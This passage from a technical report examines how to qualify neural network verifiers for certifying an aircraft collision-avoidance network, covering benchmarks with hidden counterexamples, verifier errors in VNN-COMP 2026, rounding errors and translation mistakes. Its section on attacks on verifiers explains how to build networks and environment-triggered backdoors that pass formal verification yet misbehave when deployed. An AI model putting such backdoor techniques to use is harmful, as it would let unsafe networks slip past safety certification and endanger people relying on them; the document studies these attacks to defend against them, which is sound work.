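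The same network would need level C if it could brake the aircraft, and level A or B if it steered an autonomous one. For those levels, Dmitriev and colleagues were still evaluating other measures, such as dissimilar redundant networks, new neuron coverage metrics, and monitors that detect abnormal inputs in flight.

### What testing cannot supply

The main objection to claiming no credit is that a proof can support a claim about all inputs, while testing cannot. If the company simulates 1.5 million random encounters and sees no violation, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about two in a million such encounters break the property. But if the violations occupy one billionth of the region, those simulations had only a 0.15% chance of hitting one, and a verifier might still find one.

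Claiming no credit could cause problems with the certification authority. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's guidance asks for evidence that a network is stable and robust across its whole operating domain, and no finite set of tests can certify a large input space. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 report with Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives. Cofer (2023) says one of the project's goals was to propose formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance. A company that claims no credit has to meet those objectives with other evidence.

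EASA also noted that the tools' scalability and applicability needed further development. The tools have improved for the project's example, a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. In VNN-COMP 2026, seven tools each solved all 62 problems in a Collins benchmark of networks for this kind of task.

Supporters of claiming no credit can reply that the aircraft is equally safe whether or not the proof counts as certification evidence, because the engineers have run the verifier and fixed what it found, and the authority has the full set of tests. This is a good argument for using a verifier on every project but a weaker one for forgoing credit, because a company that keeps all its tests needs to qualify the verifier only to TQL-5.

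The stronger reason to claim no credit is that the verifier leaves too many problems unsettled, but whether it does depends on the network. For a camera-based classifier with many timeouts, the company would pay for qualification and still need other evidence for the unsettled problems. For ACAS Xu, where the best tools settle every benchmark problem in under two minutes each, claiming no credit would give up useful evidence to save a fairly small amount of work.

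## Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

At TQL-5, and under ISO 26262's validation method, a company qualifies a verifier mainly by testing it. Tests can't prove that the verifier is sound, so the confidence they give depends on how serious a bug they could miss.

To catch a verifier that wrongly reports "holds", a tester needs properties known to be false, which are easy to make. The tester runs the network on some input and writes a property that sets an upper limit slightly below the output. The example network y = |x| gives 1 at x = 1, so the property y ≤ 0.999 is false, but only a thousandth of the region violates it.

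Most verifiers would correctly answer a test problem with an easily found counterexample without proving anything. Before starting a proof, they usually run a quick attack, which searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient towards worse outputs. If the attack succeeds, the verifier returns "violated" and the proof code never runs. A false "holds" can only come from the proof code, so a good test needs a counterexample that the attack misses.

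### Hiding a counterexample

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *SoundnessBench* to contain such counterexamples. The 26 networks are small two-class classifiers with 10 to 75 inputs, trained on random data. For each problem with a planted counterexample, they chose an input x₀, a region around it, and a random point near a corner of that region to serve as the counterexample. They then trained the network to misclassify that point and to correctly classify every other point that an attack found in the region.

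These two goals conflict, and training failed until Zhou and colleagues made two changes. They stopped rewarding the network once the wrong class led by 0.01 at the planted point, because a larger lead made the point easier to find. They also trained on the points from the last 300 attacks on each problem. When they used only the latest attack, the network lost its resistance to earlier ones, and no counterexample stayed hidden.

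They then ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps each, and discarded every problem whose counterexample the attacks found. That left 206 hidden counterexamples. In the two networks they measured, the planted counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classifies correctly, in regions that extend 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. They also included 260 ordinary problems, so that a developer could not assume every answer was "violated".

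### What SoundnessBench caught

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per problem. The table shows the number of false "holds" verdicts on the networks where any occurred. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, it shows results from the settings that split neurons.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, region ±0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
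| Average pooling, region ±0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tanh | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, one channel | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, three channels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned no false "holds", although neither supported the vision transformers.

The α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT errors had the same cause. An average-pooling layer slides a window over the image and outputs the mean of each window. auto_LiRPA, the library that both verifiers share, computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. The developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. A company that accepted "holds" whenever both verifiers returned it would have accepted all ten false verdicts.

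This bug was in the version of α,β-CROWN entered in VNN-COMP 2024. Marabou's unsound results appeared at VNN-COMP 2023, where it returned "holds" on every vision-transformer problem. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, and the organisers only later traced the results to Marabou's use of an outside solver. Marabou's developers suspect its connection to a part of Gurobi but have not found the exact cause.

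The results are more encouraging for plain ReLU networks like ACAS Xu's. Sixteen of the 26 networks use only ReLUs and fully connected or ordinary convolutional layers, and they account for 137 of the hidden counterexamples. No verifier returned "holds" on any of those.

### How large a bug has to be

Zhou and colleagues also measured how sensitive their test is by deliberately adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The first bug shrank the input region and the bounds on every layer by some fraction. On the four networks they tried, the first false "holds" appeared only when that fraction reached 26% to 50%. The second bug discarded a random share of the new subproblems in each round of branch and bound. That share had to reach 38% to 45% before a false "holds" appeared.

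These are enormous errors. A verifier that ignored a third of its subproblems would have passed.

The likely reason is that a verifier has to finish its search before it can return a false "holds". Suppose the bug discards 30% of new subproblems. Each split creates two, of which 1.4 survive on average, so the number of open subproblems keeps growing unless the bounds settle enough of them. The subproblem that contains the counterexample has a 3% chance of surviving ten rounds. The verifier has probably discarded the counterexample by then, but it still runs out of time on the other subproblems and returns "unknown", which looks like a correct result.

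Timeouts also weaken some of the clean results. α,β-CROWN returned no false "holds" on the vision transformers, but it also proved none of the ordinary problems on them. A verifier that never returns "holds" on a type of network can't return a false one, so that test gives little evidence about its bounds for transformers. The lack of false "holds" is stronger evidence on the simplest convolutional networks, where it proved 45% of the ordinary problems.

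### Logic formulas as networks

Problems with known answers can also come from logic. SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino, starts from random formulas that combine true-or-false variables. Fifty are satisfiable, meaning some choice of values makes the whole formula true, and fifty are not. Ladner and colleagues describe how each formula becomes a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

A formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if this clause fails and 0 otherwise. The network's first output can be 1 minus the sum of these terms, which reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The second output has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, for example by summing ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over the variables x. Each of these terms is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. This construction needs one neuron per clause and two per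 variable, the same number as in the benchmark.

A counterexample is an input where the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the correct verdict is "violated" for 50 networks and "holds" for the other 50.

In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 problems correctly. This is good evidence that they can prove true properties, but weaker evidence of soundness, because the counterexamples are easy to find. Even n2v found all 50 counterexamples, though it proved none of the 50 true properties. If it had returned "holds" whenever its search failed, it would have got a perfect score without proving anything. Satisfiable formulas with only one solution would make a stricter test of soundness.

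### Tests that compare a verifier with itself

One recent method can expose a verifier's errors even when the correct answer is unknown. ACT, the University of New South Wales entry in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the values lie within the bounds the verifier computed. The competition report credits the method to a 2026 paper by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui.

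This check would immediately catch the faulty program that dropped the constant from its upper line. That program uses h₁ ≤ x/2, which gives a limit of 0.5 at x = 1, where the neuron's value is 1. The check would also catch much smaller versions of the shrinking bug. If a verifier shrank each input's range by 5% in a region with 25 inputs, a random input from the true region would fall outside the shrunken one 72% of the time.

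This check would not catch discarded subproblems, because the bounds on the remaining ones are correct. To catch them, a tester could have the verifier record every region it settles, then confirm that each sampled input falls inside one of those regions. Both checks need access to the verifier's internal data, which is easier to get from an open-source program.

The other method rewrites the network without changing what it computes. ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, adds neurons that can be either active or inactive, which makes the property harder to verify. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, a neuron that receives x + 2 is always active. The expression 2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) gives the same value but uses two neurons that switch at x = 0.

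Li and Nguyen designed ReluSplitter to produce harder benchmarks. It turns one verification problem into many harder ones with the same answer, so it can also test soundness. If a verifier returns "holds" for one version and finds a real counterexample in another, the "holds" result is wrong. When the answer to the original problem is known, the answers to the harder versions are known too. The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter problems, some of them based on ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 120, and only Agate had any results counted as incorrect.

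### The errors in VNN-COMP 2026

The organisers counted 1,135 incorrect results across the 24 benchmarks of the main track. That figure combines "holds" verdicts that another tool refuted with "violated" verdicts that lacked a valid counterexample. An engineer would notice the second kind of error when replaying the input.

The report marks both kinds with the same cross. The results for each benchmark still narrow down the possibilities, because a tool can't return a false "holds" on a true property. If other tools have proved a property, an incorrect result on it must be a bad counterexample. If a counterexample exists, the error could be either kind. Borderline cases aside, this gives:

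| Tool | Incorrect results | Where | What the results imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | Mostly bad counterexamples, from a known bug |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) | At least 58 on false properties, either kind |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) | Either kind |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | All on satisfiable formulas, either kind |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) | Seven of either kind, and at least two bad counterexamples |
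| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation | Either kind |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | On a satisfiable formula, either kind |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | Either kind |

PyRAT, vibecheck, NNV, n2v and Bright had no incorrect results.

Agate's total looks the worst but is the easiest to explain. Its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of its "violated" verdicts.

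SuperSimple's 14 errors are probably bad counterexamples too. It gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, as α,β-CROWN does, and α,β-CROWN answered all of the same problems correctly.

ACT's seven errors on the distribution-shift benchmark, which has 64 true properties and eight false ones, are more worrying. ACT proved all 64, found one counterexample and got the other seven wrong. It would have had the same score if it had returned "holds" for 71 of the 72 problems, and an assessor would need the raw output to know whether it did.

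α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems without an error. These problems are useful for checking a tool's installation, but they have been public for years, so they are a poor test of how the tool handles problems its developers have not seen.

### What a guess can score

A good competition record is weak evidence of soundness, as SobolBox shows. It spreads sample inputs evenly over the input region, refines the search around the highest and lowest outputs, and returns "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

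SobolBox returned 204 "holds" verdicts that the organisers counted as correct. Even if both of its incorrect results were false "holds" verdicts, 99% of its "holds" verdicts were right. Tools that, unlike SobolBox, produce proofs confirmed at least 195 of the 204. The benchmarks contain few violations that are hard to find, so a program that samples well can usually guess the correct verdict.

An incorrect answer loses only 15 times as many points as a correct one gains, so guessing "holds" raises the expected score whenever the guess is more than about 94% likely to be right. A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, which limits the penalty for making many errors. NeuralSAT made 86 errors on safeNLP and had −3,270 points there, which counted as zero, and it still finished fourth overall.

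In four benchmarks with 484 problems in total, no tool found a counterexample. A program that answered "holds" to every problem without analyzing it would have placed first or tied for first on all four.

One benchmark uses vision transformers, like the one where Marabou went wrong in 2023. ACT returned "holds" for all of the benchmark's 200 problems, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT was much weaker elsewhere. It proved 35 properties on one set of image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and one on SAT ReLU, where α,β-CROWN proved 50.

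ACT's 200 verdicts may all be correct, because the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with easily found counterexamples. But if any were wrong, nothing in the competition could have shown it. The verdicts also affected the other tools' scores, which depend on the best result for each benchmark. α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points out of 100 on the transformers and would have received 100 if ACT had not taken part.

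The organisers say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth where a benchmark has them. They did not do so in 2026, even on SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU.

### Comparing the years

Earlier competitions had fewer tools that could refute a false "holds". Seven tools completed the 2025 competition (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), compared with 13 in 2026. On the 60 SoundnessBench problems of 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, vibecheck found 39, and no other tool found more than 14. Vibecheck was new that year, and without it there would have been very little to check α,β-CROWN's verdicts against.

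α,β-CROWN's success there also shows that hidden counterexamples don't stay hidden. Its own team proposed this benchmark, and its attack has improved since Zhou and colleagues ran their tests, when it found few of the planted points. Zhou and colleagues recommend training new networks whenever a verifier gains a stronger attack.

The number of incorrect results is a poor measure of progress from year to year. The tools, benchmarks and settings change, and in 2026 the organisers tightened their rules for accepting counterexamples. PyRAT ran on a CPU machine in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so its clean 2026 record may not apply to the CPU configuration that the ACAS Xu company would qualify.

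Developers also choose their tools' settings after seeing the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN has a separate competition version, which its team says people should use only to reproduce the results. A company that installs the main version would be qualifying a different program from the one that won the competition.

### A test suite for qualification

The ACAS Xu company could do better than the competition with a modest amount of work, because it needs to cover only one kind of network. Its suite could include:

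- **False properties of its own networks.** Engineers search for the highest output in a region for several hours, then set the limit slightly below it. The verifier passes if it returns "violated" or "unknown".
- **The same properties with the attack switched off.** This forces the proof code to deal with a false property. The setting differs from the one the company will use, so the suite needs both runs.
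- **Hidden counterexamples.** The company trains a few networks of the ACAS Xu shape by the SoundnessBench method and keeps them from the verifier's developers.
- **True properties with independent proofs.** Marabou's certificates for ACAS Xu could supply these, if the company checks them with a separate program.
- **Rewritten networks.** ReluSplitter can produce harder versions of all of these problems.

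The company should also record how many of the false properties the verifier left "unknown" with the attack off. If it never finishes, the tests provide little evidence of whether it is sound. Smaller regions would help, because the verifier can then settle every part except the one containing the violation.

The company can test the suite by running it on deliberately broken copies of the verifier. One copy could drop the constant from the upper line, another could shrink every bound by 5%, and a third could discard 1% of the subproblems. If a broken copy passes, the suite needs more problems. DO-330 does not require this at TQL-5, but it would show the authority which errors the tests can detect.

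The number of tests matters less than the choice of problems. If a verifier gives no false "holds" in 300 tests, the company can say with 95% confidence that the verifier's error rate is below 1% on problems of the same kind. SobolBox came close to that standard on the competition's problems without proving any of its answers.

PyRAT's source is closed, so the company could run the test problems on it but would need CEA's help to check its internal bounds or build deliberately broken copies.

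## Rounding errors in proofs and in deployed networks

Tests with known answers can expose coding mistakes in a verifier, but they are less likely to expose rounding errors, which are usually too small to change a verdict.

Rounding can undermine a "holds" verdict in two ways. The verifier may round its bounds so that they no longer enclose every possible value. The network on the aircraft also rounds, so it may violate a property that the verifier proved for the same network in exact arithmetic. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume exact real arithmetic both in their own calculations and in the deployed network.

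### A sum that depends on its order

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) fits, but 2²⁴ + 1 does not, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. As a result:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0
(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that an ONNX file does not necessarily fix the order of floating-point operations. Two programs can therefore run the same file and get different outputs.

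A small network can turn this into a wrong verdict. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1, that three hidden neurons h₁, h₂ and h₃ each compute ReLU(x), and that the output is

y = 2²⁵h₁ + h₂ − 2²⁵h₃

In exact arithmetic the large terms cancel and y = x. In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer that adds from left to right loses the middle term and gets y = 0 for every x. (With 2²⁴ as the weight, it would lose the term at x = 1 but not at every x.)

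The property y ≤ 0.5 is false, because y reaches 1. A verifier that substitutes backwards in 32-bit arithmetic must add the coefficients of x. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 0, derives y ≤ 0 and returns "holds". The quick attack that runs before the proof would also miss the violation if it used the same order, because it would compute an output of 0 everywhere. If the aircraft's software adds the two large terms first, the output is x, and half of the region violates the property.

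The second kind of failure can occur even when the verifier makes no mistake. For x between 0.5 and 1, the property y ≥ 0.4 is true in exact arithmetic, with a margin of 0.1, so a proof checker that calculates with exact fractions would correctly accept a proof of it. But if the aircraft's software adds from left to right, the output is 0 for every input in this range, which violates the property. Exact proof checking therefore protects against rounding errors in the verifier but not in the deployed network.

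### Attacks on verifiers

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network of this kind for 64-bit arithmetic, where the same loss occurs with weights above 2⁵³. They tested it on MIPVerify, a verifier that translates the network into a MILP, using three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). Each of the 8,500 versions of the network had a counterexample, but MIPVerify missed all of them with every solver. A company that compared MIPVerify's verdicts across the three solvers would therefore not have detected the error.

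Weights of that size are easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues also spread them over 20 or 50 extra layers, which reduced the typical weight to about 6.5 or 2.1, respectively. MIPVerify still missed the counterexample whenever the product of the weights was above 2⁵⁴.

Zombori and colleagues then described how to hide a backdoor in an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits. A slightly bright pixel in the top left corner switches on behaviour chosen by the attacker, yet the network still passes verification. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defends against this attack, but they expect that others are possible. The backdoor matters for certification because a supplier could submit the network's structure for verification and still control the order of additions in the product.

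Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker does not need to choose the weights. They trained image classifiers on deliberately perturbed images, a standard way to make them more robust, and looked for inputs that would refute MIPVerify's robustness verdicts. Their method has three steps:

1. Dim a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove that the network is robust around it. Reducing the brightness by a further ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
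2. Use MIPVerify to find the point in the region where the network comes closest to changing its answer.
3. Change that point by random amounts of about 0.0000002 until rounding tips the network into another class.

They repeated this for five implementations of the same convolutional layer in PyTorch, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, and found false verdicts for each. Different implementations round differently, so each needed its own search.

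The first step limits the attack's practical significance, because the dimmed images are deliberately at the very edge of what MIPVerify can prove. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a more realistic result, with misclassified images inside the certified distance of unaltered test images. Murray attributes this to rounding in the certifier's own calculation, which made the certified distance too large.

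Murray describes a newer attack in which Szász and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by the computing environment, such as its precision or order of summation. The work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, and slides about it by the car-parts maker Continental (2026) show the underlying sums. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so a network can use it to detect which of the two it is running in. Another sum detects the order of additions, which may differ between a CPU and a GPU.

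This attack is relevant to the ACAS Xu company because its engineers would verify the network on a workstation but run it on an avionics computer. A backdoor could stay off on the workstation and switch on in the aircraft. Ordinary tests on the avionics computer would probably expose it, unless the attacker had also tied it to a rare input. The company therefore has a good reason to keep those tests even if it claims credit for a proof.

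### Rounding in ordinary networks

The evidence is more reassuring for networks that were not built to deceive a verifier, such as those a company trains for its own use. Murray tested three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers whose robustness the Dafny program by Tobler and colleagues had certified. The search found counterexamples for all three, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances people normally use for these networks (0.141 to 0.3), it found no counterexample to any certified test image.

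Murray then changed the digit classifier's weights so that the network added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This left the certificates unchanged and lowered the accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had a nearby image that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

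A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic treats the two kinds of network almost identically. A good safety record on ordinary networks therefore depends on their rounding errors being small, which somebody has to check for each network.

Manino and colleagues give another indication of how often rounding matters. They translated VNN-COMP problems into C code and replayed the known counterexamples. For two of the 208 violated properties, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version, so about 1% of these verdicts depended on how the network was implemented.

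### Rounding outward

The usual remedy for rounding in the verifier is to round every bound outward, as PyRAT does on a CPU. This loses little precision with 64-bit numbers.

Rounding a verifier's limits outward does not automatically cover the network's own rounding errors. Continental's slides illustrate this with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. A verifier that adds 1 + 1 first needs no rounding, so its lower and upper limits are both 2⁵³ + 2. A network that adds 2⁵³ + 1 first loses each 1 to rounding and outputs 2⁵³, which lies outside those limits.

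Continental and the University of Szeged have written two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that are meant to give correct bounds for sums computed in any order. In February 2026 Continental listed them as upcoming work and described their approach as uniquely capable of bounding such sums.

Other verifiers model the network's floating-point arithmetic directly. FMIPVerify extends the MILP approach by giving each calculation an interval that allows for rounding. Murray notes that FMIPVerify's tests used images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth as large as Murray's own. ERAN, which uses bound propagation, can handle larger networks, but its 32-bit mode adds an allowance for rounding to every product. These allowances accumulate so quickly that ERAN could prove robustness for almost none of the test images on four of the five networks in Murray's comparison.

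### Bounding the network's own error

Murray's certifier handles the two kinds of rounding separately. The Dafny program accepts an output if its lead m is greater than Lε, the most that the lead can change within distance ε. Murray's check is

m − Lε − E > 0

where E limits how far rounding can move the lead, both at the original input and at every other input within ε of it.

The program calculates E layer by layer. The error leaving a layer is at most the error entering it, multiplied by the most that the layer can amplify it, plus the layer's own rounding error. When a neuron adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic, its rounding error is at most about n/2²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of the additions.

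For the network with weights of 2²⁵, the sizes add up to about 2²⁶ at x = 1, so the possible error is about 3 × 2²⁶/2²⁴ = 12. The output is never more than 1, so a check of this kind would not accept either property. For a neuron that adds 50 products of ordinary size, as in an ACAS Xu network, the error is at most about three millionths of their total size. In 16-bit arithmetic, it could reach 2.4% of that total.

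The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray's program could certify. For the last column, the program also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the rounding error at each input, which gives a tighter limit.

| Task | Assuming exact arithmetic | 32-bit, worst case | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
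| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The program also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It lost few certificates except on the colour photographs, where inputs have many more dimensions and are large relative to ε. It could certify nothing in 16-bit arithmetic and lost no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic.

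The 64-bit result suggests that small networks could simply be run in 64-bit arithmetic. The ACAS Xu company could do this with its networks, which would make the rounding errors about 500 million times smaller. The weights would keep their exact values, because the 64-bit format can represent every 32-bit number exactly.

Jia and Rinard suggest using networks that calculate with integers instead of floating-point numbers. Integers add up to the same total in any order, unless the total is too large to store. The verifier must then analyze the integer network, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* notes that verifiers for floating-point networks do not necessarily work on integer ones.

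### Checking the C code

A company could also verify the program that will run on the aircraft, using a tool that analyzes C code and the exact floating-point arithmetic it performs. The C code specifies details that the ONNX file leaves open. This analysis would also reveal rounding effects. For example, the activation function SoftSign should never decrease as its input grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger input.

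Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

| Tool | Correct | False "holds" | False "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
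| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the tools gave wrong verdicts. Most of these were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but would not hide a fault. PeSCo's ten errors are dangerous because they could hide a fault, and all of them were on networks built from logic formulas.

ESBMC looks best for certification, with 162 correct verdicts and no errors, though Manino and colleagues all work on it. An earlier version, however, gave 295 wrong verdicts on the same programs because of a mistake in an unrelated algorithm, which nobody noticed until the first version of this benchmark appeared. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114.

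Scale is the larger problem. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 problems with control networks of 64 to 256 neurons per layer, and the other seven tools solved none. An ACAS Xu network is about as large, so the company could not count on this method for the whole network. It could use a software verifier on single functions and small layers, where the tools did best, and a neural network verifier for the property.

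### Borderline counterexamples

Rounding also affects "violated" verdicts. An engineer checks these by replaying the counterexample, but the replay also involves rounding. In earlier years VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance on the property's constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the constraints can make a true property false. One tool could then prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both would count as correct.

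Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample counts against other tools only if it violates the property exactly. A tolerance of 0.0001 applies only when scoring the tool that found the counterexample. The organisers run the network on every submitted input using ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU.

This makes the scoring reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it can't decide borderline cases for every implementation. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so an input that violates the property in exact arithmetic may satisfy it there, and the reverse can happen on another computer. In extreme cases, such as the network with weights of 2²⁵, the results can differ by far more than 0.0001. If ONNX Runtime added from left to right, it would calculate y = 0 at x = 1 and reject a genuine counterexample to y ≤ 0.5.

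No fixed tolerance suits every network. A tolerance of 0.0001 is smaller than a single rounding step for outputs above 1,024, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are more than 0.0001 apart. For a network whose scores differ by only a few ten-thousandths, the same tolerance could hide a real difference between two advisories.

The competition needs a rule that treats all tools alike, but the company only needs to know what happens on one aircraft computer. The company should replay each counterexample on that computer as well as in ONNX Runtime, and investigate if either run shows a violation.

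### What the operational requirements would say

The earlier draft of the tool operational requirements said only that the verifier gives verdicts about one stated way of computing the network. For the ACAS Xu company, a fuller version might require that:

- the verdict applies to the network in 32-bit arithmetic on the aircraft's computer, which rounds to the nearest number and does not replace very small results with zero;
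- the verdict applies whatever order the computer adds the terms in;
- the verifier rounds its own limits outward and refuses to run on hardware where it cannot;
- it returns "holds" only if the property has a margin larger than a calculated limit on the network's rounding error over the whole region;
- it returns "unknown" if a number could become too large to store, or if the network contains a function that the error calculation does not cover.

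The conditions on the aircraft's computer come from the assumptions in Murray's proofs. The proofs do not yet cover special-purpose accelerators or activation functions that round, such as tanh. ReLU does not round, because it either copies its input or returns zero.

PyRAT on a CPU could meet the requirement on outward rounding. The company would need a separate program to bound the network's rounding error. That program could use Murray's method, since the error limit depends only on the weights and the size of the inputs. It would also need qualification, probably at TQL-5 if the company keeps its other tests, because an error limit that is too small could allow a false "holds" result.

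The network with weights of 2²⁵ would provide two good test cases. The tool should not return "holds" for y ≤ 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1, which tests the verifier's own rounding, or for y ≥ 0.4 when x is between 0.5 and 1, which tests whether the verifier allows for the network's rounding.

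## Errors in translating the network and the property

A proof about rounding is useful only if the verifier and the aircraft's computer use the same network. Engineers train a network in a framework such as Keras or PyTorch and export it to an ONNX file. The verifier's parser builds one copy of the network from that file, while a code generator and a compiler build another for the aircraft. A mistake in building either copy can result in a correct proof about a network that differs from the one on the aircraft. The property is also translated, from an engineer's sentence to a VNN-LIB file.

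### What can change along the way

*TorchLean* lists the ordinary causes of translation errors, including wrong array shapes, number formats, padding conventions and preprocessing. These errors are hard to notice because the program often keeps running.

| Step | What can change silently | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export to ONNX | Padding | An image needs an odd number of extra pixels, and the exporter adds the odd one on the wrong side |
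| Export to ONNX | Training mode | Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, stays on |
| Reading the file | Operator versions and defaults | The tool fills in a missing setting with the default from a different version |
| Simplification | Merged layers | The tool multiplies two weight tables together and rounds the result |
| Quantisation | Number format | A sum no longer fits in the smaller format |
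| Deployment | Input scaling | The aircraft's code divides by a different constant from the one used in training |

Operator versions can cause translation errors because ONNX changes its operators often. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports that ONNX had published 18 operator sets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. One update changed Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For an array of 10 classes at 4 positions, the default before operator set 13 made all 40 numbers add up to 1. The default now makes the 4 numbers for each class add up to 1. For a list of 10 scores the two versions agree, so tests on a simple classifier would not reveal that a tool had used the wrong one.

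The ONNX checker gives limited protection. The ONNX project's security documentation warns that loading a file does not run the checker, and that a file that passes may still contain operations that break the specification.

The best-documented translation error is the average-pooling bug that SoundnessBench exposed in auto_LiRPA. Because of it, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used bounds for a different network from the one in the file.

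Translating the network into code that runs on the aircraft carries similar risks. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) moved two helicopter networks from Keras to an avionics processor. They always had to edit the exported ONNX file because the C code generators did not support everything in it. None of the generators supported the recurrent layers in one network, so the team rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software. emmtrix's *New Release* (2026) reports that its generator passes 1,416 of the 1,802 official ONNX tests. Failing the other 386 is a much greater risk if the generator produces wrong numbers than if it stops with an error.

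Input scaling is often not stored in the ONNX file, so comparing network files does not check it. ACAS Xu subtracts 19,791 feet from the distance to the intruder and divides the result by 60,261 before passing it to the network. The range in Property 3, from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, appears in the VNN-LIB file as roughly −0.3035 to −0.2986. If an engineer entered 1500 and 1800 instead, the tool would check the property for an intruder more than 90 million feet away.

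### Networks altered to fit the verifier

Engineers also change networks on purpose, because a verifier or file format cannot handle the original. The benchmark descriptions collected by Ladner and colleagues include several examples:

- A database index used several small networks in a tree, with the first choosing which one to run next. Verifiers could not handle the choice, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree.
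- A property of an aircraft taxiing controller compared its output with its input. VNN-LIB could not express that comparison, so the proposers added connections that carry the input through to the output.
- A property of a power-grid model needed sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB also lacked, so the proposers built the calculation into the network.

The replacement index is a different network, so a proof about it does not apply to the tree. The other two changes keep the original network intact inside a larger one, but they move part of the property into the ONNX file, where an assessor who reads only the VNN-LIB file would miss it. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a specification tool that automatically edits a network's graph to include part of the property.

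### A file that describes the violation

A VNN-LIB file describes what would count as a counterexample, so its writer must negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. An error that leaves real counterexamples out of the description can make a false property appear proved.

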